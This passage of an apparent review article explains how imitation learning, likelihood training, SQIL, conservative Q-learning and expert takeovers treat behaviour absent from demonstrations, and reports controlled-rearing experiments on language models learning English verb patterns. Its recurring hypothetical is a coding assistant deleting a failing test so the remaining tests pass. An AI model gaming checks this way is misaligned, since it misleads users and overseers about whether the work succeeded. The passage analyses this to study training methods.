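Joshi and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for situations drawn at random. After training on m demonstrations, the learner answers each new question with the weights it had at a randomly chosen point in training. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate is at most (16 log₂ N + 12 log₂(2/δ))/m, where N is the number of candidate rules. For a million candidate rules, about 7,700 demonstrations guarantee an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. The guarantee holds however the expert chooses among the correct answers, even if the expert always gives the same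 one.

The guarantee requires that the true rule be among the candidates and that the recorded situations be independent draws from the situations in which the learner will work. For an expert who sometimes makes mistakes, Joshi and his co-authors provide a version of the method with gentler updates. It does nearly as well as the expert but may need far more demonstrations.

Storage is also a serious obstacle, because a direct implementation has to store a weight for every rule. If the rules are all the possible settings of a neural network, their number grows exponentially with the size of the network. Joshi and his co-authors expect that simpler approximations are possible, but leave open whether these would work for training large language models.

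### Questions that demonstrations cannot settle

The guarantee also requires a finite list of rules. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the list is infinite and each question has at most ℓ right answers. It compares learners that see one right answer to each question, learners that see all the right answers, and learners that propose an answer and find out whether it is right.

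One of their examples is easy to restate in terms of failing tests. Suppose an assistant can report a failure to the user, apply repair A or apply repair B. Under most of the candidate rules, reporting is always acceptable and so is exactly one of the repairs, but which repair is acceptable varies unpredictably from failure to failure. Under one remaining rule, both repairs are always acceptable and reporting never is.

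If the experts never report failures, their recordings can look the same in both cases. An assistant that always reports will always be wrong if the remaining rule is true, and one that always applies a repair may be wrong half the time if one of the other rules is true. More recordings don't help, because they contain no information about which repair suits a new failure or whether reporting would have been acceptable.

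Under these rules, asking an expert one question, whether reporting is acceptable, would be enough, and the answer would be more useful than any number of demonstrations. If reporting is acceptable, the assistant can always report, and if it isn't, either repair will work.

Hanneke and colleagues also find the exact condition under which demonstrations are enough. If the right answers are 1 and 2 and the expert always gives 2, the learner can't rule out a wrong rule that accepts 2 and 3, because that rule always fits the demonstrations. But the learner can answer 2, which both the wrong rule and the correct one accept. In general, the learner has to find answers accepted by every rule it can't rule out.

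If several sets of at most ℓ answers have no answer in common, then some group of at most ℓ + 1 of those sets also has none in common, so the learner only has to consider groups of at most ℓ + 1 rules. Hanneke and his co-authors prove that, if the true rule is among the candidates, demonstrations are enough exactly when a learner shown complete sets of right answers could learn to give answers that up to ℓ + 1 rules share.

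Even when demonstrations are enough, a learner may need many more of them than complete sets of answers. If each question has up to ℓ right answers, the number of demonstrations needed to reach an error rate of ε may grow in proportion to 1/ε^ℓ, while the number of complete sets grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. With up to three right answers, halving the error rate could require eight times as many demonstrations but only about twice as many complete sets. This worst case arises with infinitely many rules, so it doesn't contradict the guarantee for finite lists.

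Demonstrations are even less reliable if none of the candidate rules is exactly right. Suppose the recordings show responses A, B and C equally often. Perhaps A and B were both acceptable in two-thirds of the situations, and only C was acceptable in the rest. But the recordings would look the same if the exception had been A or B instead of C. The learner can't determine which response is the exception, and therefore the worst choice, so the safest policy is to choose at random. This gives an error rate of 44%, while the best rule would have an error rate of 33%. Hanneke and his co-authors prove that no learner can guarantee a smaller gap in such a case.

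### Demonstrations meant to teach

An absence can be much more informative when the expert is teaching, because a teacher chooses examples with the learner in mind. Suppose a toy is equally likely to have one function or two. If there is a second function, someone who knows the toy and is explaining it might show that function 80% of the time, while someone who pressed a button by accident might reveal it only 10% of the time. If a child sees just one function, the probability that there is another falls from 50% to 17% after the explanation, but only to 47% after the accident.

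Researchers can create this difference by changing what the demonstrator says. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* describes online studies of children aged three to eight that used both kinds of demonstration. In one, a teacher said, "I'm going to show you how my toy works." In the other, the teacher claimed never to have seen the toy and set off its function by accident.

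Bonawitz and co-authors (2011) found that teaching can lead children to draw too strong a conclusion. According to the summary in *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*, a teacher showed children one function of a toy that had several, and the children then focused almost entirely on that function. Children who saw no demonstration were more likely to explore the toy and discover its other functions. The children who were taught could reasonably expect a teacher to show everything important, but this teacher hadn't, so the functions they overlooked resemble false negatives.

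A teacher's presence doesn't necessarily have this effect. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (Zsoldos and Király, 2025) compared preschool children who received a demonstration with others who were encouraged by an adult to explore. The adult's teaching signals did not restrict the children's later exploration when nobody demonstrated the toy and the children could discover how it worked.

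A few words can also distinguish a convention from a personal habit. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* describes research by Clegg and Legare in which children watched someone perform unnecessary actions while completing a task. The children were more likely to copy these actions, and to teach them to others, after hearing "this is how we do it" than after "this is how she always does it".

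Recordings of ordinary work seldom include such remarks, but a company that asks experts to record demonstrations for training could request them. A programmer could explain whether they kept a failing test because the team forbids deleting tests or because they preferred to repair the code. Without such an explanation, even a demonstration made for teaching can mislead, because a programmer with only ten minutes may show one good method and leave out several others that are just as good.

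## What likelihood training does with absent behaviour

Most systems that learn from expert recordings use likelihood training, which adjusts a model to raise the probability it gives to the recorded actions. Language models learn this way in pretraining, on large collections of text, and in supervised fine-tuning, on demonstrations. Likelihood training makes missing behaviour less likely even without a step to identify it, because the probabilities of all possible actions in a situation add up to 1, so raising one means lowering others.

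### A single training step

A model typically gives each possible action k a score, z_k. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, with p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). If the expert took action y, training minimises the loss −log p_y, which equals −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j). The derivative of this loss with respect to z_k is p_k − 1 for the expert's action and p_k for every other action. Training moves each score against its derivative, so the score of the expert's action rises and every other score falls.

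Suppose a coding assistant faces a failing test and gives probability 0.5 to repairing the code, 0.3 to reporting the failure and 0.2 to deleting the test. The expert repairs the code. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the three scores are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so a gradient step of size 1 raises the score for repairing the code by 0.5 and lowers the other two by 0.3 and 0.2. The new probabilities are about 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14.

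The push against an action the expert didn't take equals the probability the model gave it. An absence therefore has the most effect where the model gave the missing behaviour the highest probability, much as Chomsky suggested it should. But the push doesn't depend on whether the action is wrong. In this example, reporting the failure may be acceptable, yet its score fell further than the score for deletion.

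Over many recordings of the same situation, the average derivative is p_k − q_k, where q_k is the share of recordings in which the expert took action k. If the expert never took the action, q_k is zero, so the push against it never reverses, but it weakens as the action becomes less likely. If the assistant starts with even odds between repair and deletion and is trained with steps of size 1, the probability of deletion falls to 1% after about 50 recorded repairs and to 0.1% after about 500.

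The learner could distinguish acceptable from unacceptable absences if it were given the expert's probability of taking each action. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) contrasts imitation learning, where the learner gets only the action taken, with knowledge distillation, where one neural network learns from another's probabilities for every action. Suppose the teacher would repair the code half the time, report the failure half the time and never delete the test. The derivatives in the example become 0 for repairing, −0.2 for reporting and 0.2 for deleting, so training makes reporting more likely and deletion less likely. Recordings of human experts don't include these probabilities.

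Engineers can also add training steps that directly lower the probability of an unwanted action, but these steps also shift probability from less likely actions to the most likely one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how training steps change a model's predictions, calls this the squeezing effect. Suppose the assistant gives two kinds of repair probabilities of 60% and 30%, reporting 9.9% and deletion 0.1%. One step of size 1 against deletion changes these to about 68%, 25%, 6.8% and 0.02%. The second repair and reporting together lose about eight percentage points, while deletion loses less than a tenth of a point. According to the thesis, the effect is worse when the penalised action is already unlikely, as an action missing from the training data often is.

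### Other situations and shared parameters

Likelihood training directly lowers the probability of an action only in situations that occur in the data. If no test fails in any recording, no training step directly changes the probability of deleting a failing test. What the assistant does when a test fails then depends on what it learned in other situations, because a neural network uses many of the same parameters (its adjustable numbers) in every situation.

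Sharing parameters between situations can make an absent behaviour more likely. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper about models that refuse harmless requests, gives an approximate formula for how a training step on one situation changes the probabilities in another. The change is proportional to the derivatives in the first situation, multiplied by a matrix that measures how much the same parameters affect the scores in both. If no parameters affect both, the probabilities in the second situation don't change.

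In an extreme case, the assistant uses a single score for deleting both unused functions and failing tests, and the score for the alternative is fixed at zero. It starts with a 50% probability of deletion in each situation. Training on one recording of an expert deleting an unused function, with a step of size 1, raises the probability of deleting a failing test to 62%. If the recordings contain nine deleted functions for every repaired test, the assistant ends with a 90% probability of deletion in both situations, even though no expert deleted a failing test.

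If the assistant also has a separate adjustment for each situation, it can eventually fit both situations. The probability of deleting a failing test rises at first, because most of the recordings favour deletion. It falls once the assistant has learned to delete unused functions and the recordings of repaired tests produce the larger derivatives. Bowerman's daughters also made more errors for a time and then stopped, though we can't conclude from this small model that the cause was the same. Experiments on edited corpora can test whether real language models behave this way.

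### Probability for things never seen

Likelihood training also discourages a model from treating all unseen behaviour as impossible. If a model assigns zero probability to an action that occurs, the loss is infinite. To predict new recordings well, a model has to reserve some probability for behaviour missing from its training data.

The Good-Turing estimate gives the probability that the next action will be one not yet recorded. If 400 of 10,000 recorded actions occurred exactly once, that probability is about 400/10,000, or 4%. To see why, we can pick one of the 10,000 at random and treat the other 9,999 as the sample. The picked action is new to that sample only if it occurred once in the full set, and the chance of picking such an action is 4%.

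The estimate covers unseen behaviour as a whole, so it doesn't determine how likely any particular unseen action is. Nearly all of the 4% could belong to ordinary repairs that no expert happened to need, and almost none to deleting a failing test.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use this estimate to explain one source of hallucinations. They consider arbitrary facts that a model can't work out from other facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. Their result applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, the pieces of information that a calibrated language model produces with a given probability occur with that probability, on average, in natural text.

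A calibrated model has to give unseen facts about as much probability as they have in natural text. But it can't tell which unseen statements are true, and far more of the plausible ones are false. Most of the reserved probability therefore goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with 99% probability and under some assumptions about the facts, the rate of hallucination is at least

(share of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n,

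where n is the number of training documents. With 10,000 documents, the last term is 7%, so a 4% share of facts seen once guarantees nothing. With 100 million, it is only 0.07%.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the result to question-answering models that can say "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model to give false answers to at least about 20% of questions about birthdays. With 100 million training examples, the exact bound is about 18% minus any miscalibration.

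The proof turns the model into a classifier that counts an answer as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. If the model misjudges 10% of a test set made up of half valid answers and half random errors, it must produce errors at least about 20% of the time when it generates answers, less some correction terms. For birthdays missing from the training data, no method can reliably tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so a calibrated model that has to cover them will make errors.

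Likelihood training tends to produce calibrated models for the same reason that it pushes down absent actions. Kalai and colleagues consider scaling the probabilities of all answers above the threshold up or down together. The derivative of the loss with respect to this scaling is these answers' share of the model's output minus their share of the training distribution. If the two shares differ, a small rescaling would reduce the loss, so training hasn't finished.

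A later paper, *Innovation* (2026), proves that if any factual statements are missing from a calibrated model's training data, the model must give some probability to statements outside that data. The paper also relates the total probability of these new statements to the rate of false ones.

Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear repeatedly or that follow a rule, such as the results of arithmetic. So if the recordings contain thousands of failing tests and no deletions, a calibrated coding assistant can make deleting a failing test very unlikely. Their main result is more relevant to choices with no general rule behind them, such as which test a particular team agreed to remove.

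It also doesn't apply to every finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise says "I don't know", would never hallucinate, though it wouldn't be calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning.

### Situations the expert never entered

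An assistant that imitates experts can make a small mistake that puts it in a situation no expert would have reached. Likelihood training gave it no direct guidance for that situation, so it is more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this compounding error.

Suppose an assistant has a 1% chance at each turn of leaving the situations it knows, and never returns to them. On average, it spends about seven turns of a 40-turn session in unfamiliar situations, and about 25 turns of an 80-turn session. If it recovered immediately each time, the averages would be 0.4 and 0.8.

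Recent theory has changed the explanation of when this happens. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Foster and co-authors showed in 2024 that plain imitation has no inherent disadvantage in long tasks if the learner can represent the expert's policy accurately. Many learners can't, such as a small model trained to copy a large one. Imitation is also harder when actions vary continuously, as a robot's movements do. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) cites a proof that error can then grow exponentially with task length, unless the environment has some helpful structure.

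Viano and colleagues show that a learner can be simpler if it can ask the expert about situations the learner has reached. It then only needs to represent how much future reward the expert would obtain after each action, which can be much simpler than the expert's full policy. They prove that representing this isn't enough for a learner with only a fixed set of recordings. In simulated control tasks, their method beat the alternatives by the widest margin when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

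### Rewarding only what the expert did

If nobody can ask the expert, one option is to treat any departure from the recordings as bad by default. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) does this by giving a fixed reward of 1 to every step in the expert's recordings and 0 to every step the learner takes while practising. The learner then uses reinforcement learning to look for actions that lead to the most reward over time.

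An action with zero reward can still have value, because its value includes the rewards that follow, discounted for delay. With a discount of 1% per step, an endless run of expert steps is worth 100. An unfamiliar step that leads straight back to that run is worth 99 (ignoring a bonus that SQIL's algorithm gives for varied behaviour), while one that never leads back is worth much less. Training therefore encourages the learner to return to situations in the expert data.

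Reddy and colleagues tested this by starting learners in positions the expert had never encountered. They turned the car sideways in a car-racing game and moved the starting point in a spacecraft-landing game. The table gives the average score for the car and the success rate for the lander.

| | Car, usual start | Car, sideways | Lander, usual start | Lander, new start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 698 | −45 | 93% | 7% |
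| SQIL | 704 | 375 | 88% | 89% |
| SQIL without practice steps | not tested | not tested | 87% | 12% |
| Expert | 704 | 480 | 89% | 93% |

Without practice, SQIL did little better than plain imitation when the lander started from the new position, because the demonstrations did not show what happened there.

The fixed rewards create false negatives, since a good action earns 0 whenever the learner takes it. As the learner improves, more of its actions match what the expert would have done. By default, half of each training batch comes from the expert, so the average reward for expert-like behaviour can fall from 1 to one half, but no lower. Reddy and colleagues found that this did no harm in their tests if they stopped training once the error levelled off.

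SQIL could also fail to discourage deleting a failing test, the behaviour that matters most here. If an assistant deletes the test and the remaining tests pass, the project may look like one that an expert has just repaired. Deletion then leads in one step to a state like those in the expert data, so the assistant could assign it as high a value as a good repair that is absent from that data.

Researchers now treat SQIL as an influential early method and a standard point of comparison. *RIZE* (2025) credits it with pioneering fixed rewards for expert and learner, and *SR-Reward* (2025) presents its reward as a continuous version of SQIL's. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) lists SQIL among methods with strong results on simulated control tasks. *Generalize and Guide* (2026) uses it as a comparison and also gives a reward of 0 to demonstrations of other tasks, so even skilled behaviour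 counts as a negative example if it comes from the wrong task.

### Lowering the value of untried actions

Conservative Q-learning addresses a related problem in recordings that include rewards. A learner can use these recordings to estimate the value of each action, which is the total reward it should lead to. But its estimates for actions missing from the data are guesses, and some will be too high. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to choose the overestimated ones, and it can't try them out to correct the estimates.

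*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) adds a penalty to the training objective. In one version, the penalty is α × [log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − the average of Q(s, a) over the recorded actions], where Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in situation s and α sets the penalty's strength. Its derivative with respect to the value of action k is α(p_k − q_k), where p_k is the action's probability under a softmax of the values and q_k is its share of the recordings. This derivative has the same form as the one in likelihood training, but it applies to estimated values.

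For recorded actions, the rewards in the data counteract the penalty. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, explains that the penalty should therefore mostly lower the values of missing actions that the learner has overestimated. A coding assistant that earned a reward whenever all the tests passed might overestimate the value of deleting a test. The penalty would lower that estimate, but it would also lower the estimate for a good repair that no expert had tried.

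Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the learner does not overestimate how well its policy will do. For simplicity, their proof assumes that every action has some probability in the data, so it doesn't strictly cover actions that never occur. They report that their method often achieved two to five times the final reward of earlier methods.

Six years later, the method is still in use, though newer ones have improved on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, calls it influential because it turned learning from fixed data into a problem of cautious estimation. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) uses it as a baseline for software that tutors students. *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) compared several algorithms, and this method's value estimates were closest to the rewards in the data.

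Its main weakness is the choice of α. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites several studies that found the method extremely sensitive to α, and proposes a successor that is less sensitive and less prone to excessive caution. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that some later methods, which penalise an action according to how uncertain its value is, achieve top results with far fewer settings to adjust. α determines how strongly an action's absence counts against it, and someone has to set it without knowing how many of the missing actions are acceptable.

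### Asking the expert about the learner's own situations

A more direct solution is to ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches. In DAgger, a classic method, the learner acts, the expert supplies the correct action for each situation, and the learner trains on those answers. The training data then includes situations the expert would never have entered alone.

DAgger is difficult to use with language-model agents. Lauffer explains in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, a blog post for the AI data company Scale, that DAgger asks the expert for only one action at a time, so developers can't check whether the expert's approach would have solved the whole problem. Consulting a large expert model at every turn is also expensive.

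*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng et al., 2025) instead has the expert take over partway through a task. The learner starts fixing a software bug, and an expert model continues from where it left off after a random number of turns, up to 30. The researchers keep the session only if the final code passes its tests, and they train the learner only on the expert's part. In one example, the learner spent 29 turns failing to locate a bug before the expert found and fixed it.

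The first measurement was of how far learners drifted from the expert, based on numerical representations of each session's history. The gap widened with each turn for most of a session, even though the learners had trained on the expert's recordings.

Lauffer and colleagues then compared kinds of training data on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The larger learner, with 32 billion parameters, initially solved 31.2%. Training on 3,000 complete recordings of the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raised this to 36.0%, and training instead on a mixture of 2,000 complete recordings and 961 takeovers raised it to 40.0%. The developers of a competing model, trained only on complete recordings, had reported 40.2%, but it scored 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it. The comparison between the two sets of training data is therefore better evidence for the method than the final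 score.

The gain depended on careful data selection. When the researchers also trained the larger model on the learner's part of each session, it scored only 31.8%, and nearly all the improvement disappeared. They also had to remove sessions with long runs of repeated actions. Leaving these in reduced the score to 36.4% even though they had passed their tests, so passing did not show that every step was worth copying.

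Takeovers can also leave the original mistake uncorrected. If the learner deletes a failing test and the expert then restores it, the learner trains only on the restoration. It may learn to undo the deletion without becoming less likely to delete the test. Training pushes against the deletion directly only if the expert takes over just before it. DAgger would collect the expert's action at that point every time. The expert model also isn't told that another model took the earlier steps, so it might continue without restoring the test.

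Lauffer contrasts the method with on-policy distillation, in which the learner's reward for each action depends on the probability the expert model assigns to it. Distillation scores the deletion itself, and it can favour an acceptable alternative over a bad one even if the expert would usually do something else. But it needs the expert model's probabilities, which most companies don't provide to outside developers.

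## Testing whether language models learn from absence

A model trained to maximise likelihood may assign "she laughed him" a low probability for several reasons. Its training data may contain "she made him laugh" many times, "laugh" many times in other patterns, or few verbs like "laugh" that take an object. Researchers can't tell which of these mattered from the finished model's probabilities. To find out, they edit the training data and train new models from scratch, a method called controlled rearing. They can't do this with children, because they would have to control every sentence a child heard for years.

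### How controlled rearing works

The experimenter first chooses a form that the corpus lacks, such as "she laughed him", and checks that a model trained on the full corpus assigns it a low probability. The experimenter then makes two edited copies of the corpus. The first omits every sentence like "she made him laugh", and the second omits the same number of sentences that use the verb differently, such as "he laughed". "Laugh" is equally common in both copies, so its overall frequency can't explain a difference between the models trained on them.

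Preemption predicts that models trained without "she made him laugh" will assign the error a higher probability than models trained with it. Entrenchment alone predicts no difference, because it counts every use of the verb equally. Results also vary by chance, since training starts from random parameters and shuffles the data, so the experimenter trains several models on each copy of the data, each with a different random seed.

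It is hard to remove every sentence of a given kind from a large corpus. Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, used software to find sentences like "gave the dog a bone" and "gave a bone to the dog" in 88 million words. They then read 4,000 utterances the software had classified as something else and found one it had missed. At that rate, about 2,250 would remain among nine million utterances. One miss in 4,000 is compatible with anything from about 60 to 12,500 remaining sentences, though Yao and colleagues call 2,250 a conservative upper bound. To offset the missed sentences, they added 2,250 with the opposite word order.

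### Passives of common and invented verbs

Leong and Linzen compared their ratings of English passives with probabilities from language models. They used 18 verbs that linguists describe as resisting the passive, such as "last", and ten ordinary verbs, such as "hit". They trained five models with the design of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on 100 million words of web text, roughly as much language as an English speaker encounters by adolescence. For each pair of active and passive sentences, they measured how much the log probability fell from the active to the passive, which they call the passive drop.

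The models' passive drops correlated with people's at 0.9 when averaged by verb, and at 0.65 for individual pairs of sentences. For a separate set of 475 verbs with less consistent human ratings, the correlation by verb was only 0.42. A much simpler model that counted sequences of up to three words reached 0.68 on the original verbs, probably in part because sequences like "was lasted by" are rare.

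The figure of 0.9 doesn't show that the models had solved Baker's paradox. Leong and Linzen point out that the verbs that passivise easily were all fairly common, so the models had probably read many of them in the passive. None was a rare verb like "defenestrate", whose passive people accept without having heard it. A model that accepted only passives it had already read could therefore have done well.

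To test the effect of frequency, Leong and Linzen made ordinary verbs as rare in the passive as verbs that sound unnatural in it. "Drop" originally occurred in 3,279 active sentences with an object and 1,146 passive ones, a ratio of about three to one. For "last", the counts were 723 and four, or about 181 to one. They removed all but 18 of the passives of "drop", along with a few active sentences, to match the ratio for "last". They did the same for 12 pairs of verbs in all and trained five models on each edited corpus.

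The passive drop of the edited verb rose in all 12 cases, by two to four points. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, its passive became about 7 to 55 times less probable relative to its active. Other verbs did not change significantly. In most cases the edited verb still passivised more easily than the verb it was matched to, so frequency did not explain the whole difference.

This experiment isn't a clean test of learning from absence, because the edit removed examples of the passive. A model trained on only 18 passives of "drop" has less positive evidence that they are acceptable.

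In a second experiment, Leong and Linzen tested whether a verb is easier to use in the passive when its object undergoes a change. They changed what the verbs seemed to mean by replacing "drop" with "last" in active sentences, as in a pilot who "lasted" a bomb into the water. They also removed an equal number of the original active sentences with "last" to keep its frequency the same. Replacing 30% of a verb's active sentences in this way reduced its passive drop by an average of 1.25 points. Replacing 70% reduced it by 2.53 points, while the passive drop of unedited verbs fell by less than 0.2.

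The effect was consistent for "cost" and "resemble" but not for "last". About 87% of the uses of "last" were not in active sentences with an object, so even the larger edit changed only 9% of its uses.

In the third experiment, Leong and Linzen added an invented verb in up to 2,000 active sentences and no passive ones. If a verb is normally passive in one use in ten, 44 uses without a passive are about 100 times more likely when the passive is banned than when it is allowed. The passive drop, the amount by which passive sentences score below active ones, increased with the number of active sentences, as entrenchment predicts. But test sentences containing the new verb also scored higher with more exposure, apparently in the passive as well as the active. The drop may therefore have grown because active scores rose more, not because the passive became less probable.

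The results on meaning were also inconsistent. Some models were trained on the invented verb in sentences where the object was strongly affected, as in "The thief robbed the jewelry store", and others in sentences where it was barely affected, as in "The property bordered the national park". The passive drop was slightly larger for the first group (p = 0.049), although the hypothesis predicts a smaller one. Leong and Linzen describe this as consistent with their second experiment, but the two effects go in opposite directions. They also tested each model on the kind of sentence it was trained on, so differences between the test sentences may have contributed to the result.

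Frequency and meaning both affected the models' judgements, though the evidence for meaning is weaker. Changing only one of them did not consistently close the gap between ordinary verbs and those that resist the passive, and Leong and Linzen did not test whether changing both would. They suggest that models may also learn from related sentences, such as "Two hours were required for the meeting".

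### Verbs with and without a competing form

Passives are a poor way to separate entrenchment from preemption. An active sentence such as "The boy dropped the cup" describes an event that a passive could also describe, so it counts as evidence under both hypotheses.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, tried to separate the two hypotheses using 14 existing models with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters. They tested 80 verbs of giving and telling, like "donate", and 40 other verbs, some like "laugh" and some like "pour". For each verb, they measured how much less probable the unusual form was than the usual one under each model, in bits per word, where each bit corresponds to halving the probability.

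For LLaMA-2 7B, the difference averaged 2.41 bits for verbs of giving and telling with a strong preference for one form, and 0.33 bits for those used about equally in both. Across the 80 verbs, the differences correlated with human preferences at 0.79.

The main test compared 20 verbs that had one dominant competing form with 20 that didn't. Verbs in the two groups were about equally common overall, so entrenchment predicts little difference. LLaMA-2 7B assigned the unusual form 2.36 more bits of surprisal per word in the first group and only 0.91 more in the second. Guo and colleagues take this as decisive support for preemption.

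The choice of verbs makes this result hard to interpret. A verb went into the first group if one form made up at least 60% of its relevant uses, and could go into the second if no form made up more than 45%. Suppose a model only reproduces how often each form occurs. If a verb takes the usual form 19 times out of 20, the model will give that form 19 times the probability of the other. If the verb takes both forms equally often, the probabilities will be equal. The comparison could therefore come out the same way even if the usual form had no special role as evidence against the unusual one.

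Their measure of preemption has a similar problem. It is roughly the share of a verb's uses, across the two forms, that take the usual form, so it depends on how often the unusual form occurs. A verb with 90 usual examples and ten unusual ones scores 0.89, while a verb with 90 usual examples and no unusual ones scores 0.99. A model gets no positive evidence for the unusual form of the second verb, which could explain why the model finds that form more surprising. The measure predicted the models' surprise much better than total verb frequency (partial correlations of 0.72 and 0.24), but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of missed opportunities.

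Guo and colleagues also further trained the smallest GPT-2 model on 5,000 sentences, with five random seeds. Tripling the frequency of the usual form for ten verbs increased the difference between the forms by 0.73 bits per word. Tripling the frequency of the unusual form reduced the difference by only 0.29 bits. They argue that preemption predicts this asymmetry, but acknowledge that it could also be explained by the model's original training, in which the usual forms were already dominant.

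Several of the paper's citations are wrong. It cites "Winkler et al. (2015)" for the design of the matched-verb comparison, but its reference list identifies that work as a study of how attention affects judgements of frequency and duration. The design resembles the one that Robenalt and Goldberg used. The paper also cites Winkler et al. for a set of Robenalt and Goldberg's ratings, which it describes as 108 people rating 24 causative verbs on a seven-point scale. The experiment with 108 people actually used 14 pairs of verbs and a five-point scale. For the research on words like "asleep", the paper cites a 2009 article about invented phrasal constructions, but Boyd and Goldberg published that research in 2011.

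The paper also reports results for causative and locative verbs with a weak preference, but its list of verbs includes none in that category. These errors don't show that the measurements are wrong, and the code is public, but the exact figures are unreliable evidence until someone reproduces the results.

### Removing the competing form

Wang and colleagues directly tested preemption by training models with 115 million parameters on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. They studied "go", "laugh", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile", six verbs that don't normally take an object. For each verb, they made two edited corpora. They removed all the verb's sentences of the type "made me laugh" from one, and the same number of its other uses from the other. They trained five models on each corpus, each with a different seed, for a total of 60.

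The researchers reduced words to their basic forms in training and testing, so that "laughed" and "laughing" both counted as "laugh". They then measured the probability each model assigned to 100 errors per verb, such as "Tommy laugh Mary". A model trained on the full corpus already assigned these errors lower probabilities than the corresponding sentences with "make".

Preemption predicts that removing "made me laugh" should make "laughed me" more probable. The effect was mostly in the opposite direction. Models that never read the competing form generally found the error less probable, so the competing form had apparently served as evidence for the error. (One sentence in the paper's results section states the reverse, but the abstract and the later discussion agree on this direction.)

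Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned from verbs like "boil", which occur in both "She boiled the water" and "She got the water to boil". If verbs that occur in one pattern often occur in the other, "she made me laugh" makes "she laughed me" look more plausible. Children could make the same generalisation, but the experiments on people suggest that they also learn to treat hearing a verb in one pattern as a reason to avoid using it in the other.

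Yao and colleagues' work on verbs of giving shows how readily models transfer patterns of this kind. English speakers tend to put short phrases before long ones, so they prefer "gave it to the boy who signed up for class" to "gave the boy who signed up for class it". Models trained on ordinary text learned this preference, and a weaker form remained when Yao and colleagues balanced the two word orders after verbs of giving. It also emerged in models that had read no such sentences. When the researchers reordered sentences throughout the corpus to put long phrases first, the preference gradually disappeared. The models had learned it partly from sentences with other verbs.

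Wang and colleagues looked for the same process during training. They measured the probabilities of the errors and the correct sentences before and after each batch of data that contained a form like "made me laugh". The two generally rose or fell together, whereas under preemption they should move in opposite directions. This fits their explanation, but each batch contained about 8,000 words and markers, and the rest of the batch could also have changed both probabilities because the two test sentences share most of their words.

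The result was different when Wang and colleagues removed the competing form for all verbs at once, a total of 7,452 sentences. These models assigned the errors slightly higher probability than models trained with an equal number of other sentences removed. This is a weak form of preemption that depends on many verbs together.

One explanation is that removing all these sentences also removed the evidence connecting the two patterns. To check, Wang and colleagues removed the competing form only for 174 verbs that don't take an object, and kept it for verbs like "boil". The effect was usually only a little smaller, although for "laugh" it was negative again. Models therefore seem to learn something from the absence of objects after many similar verbs, even when they can still learn that the two patterns are related.

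The results for individual verbs are based on small edits. Only 15 sentences with "smile" and 31 with "sneeze" contained the competing form. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment without reducing words to their basic forms, the results for these two verbs reversed and favoured preemption. The other four verbs still showed no verb-specific preemption.

### What a preference score measures

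Guo and colleagues found strong preemption partly because of what they measured. Their score is the difference in loss per word between an unusual sentence and its usual counterpart, where a higher loss means a less probable sentence. The score can rise even when the unusual sentence becomes more probable, if the loss on the usual sentence falls by more. The table gives an invented example.

| | Before training on "made ... laugh" | After |
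|---|---|---|
| "Tommy laughed Mary" | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| "Tommy made Mary laugh" | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Difference | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The preference for the correct sentence has grown from 1.0 to 1.6 only because the loss on the correct sentence fell more than the loss on the error. The model now assigns the error a higher probability than before, so the larger preference does not indicate stronger avoidance of the error.

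Wang and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. When they analysed their own models with a preference score, "go", "laugh" and "sneeze" appeared to show preemption. But the error had become more probable in the models trained on the competing form, so the apparent effect must have come from a rise in the probability of the correct sentence. They also object that further training of an existing model can't show how it first learned to avoid the errors.

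One advantage of a preference score is that it accounts for how familiar the model is with a word. A model that has not been trained on an invented verb will assign low probability to every sentence containing it. As the model learns the verb, the passive may become more probable for that reason alone, even if the model is also learning that the verb resists the passive. Leong and Linzen's score largely removes this effect. Wang and colleagues instead limit it by keeping the verb equally common in both corpora.

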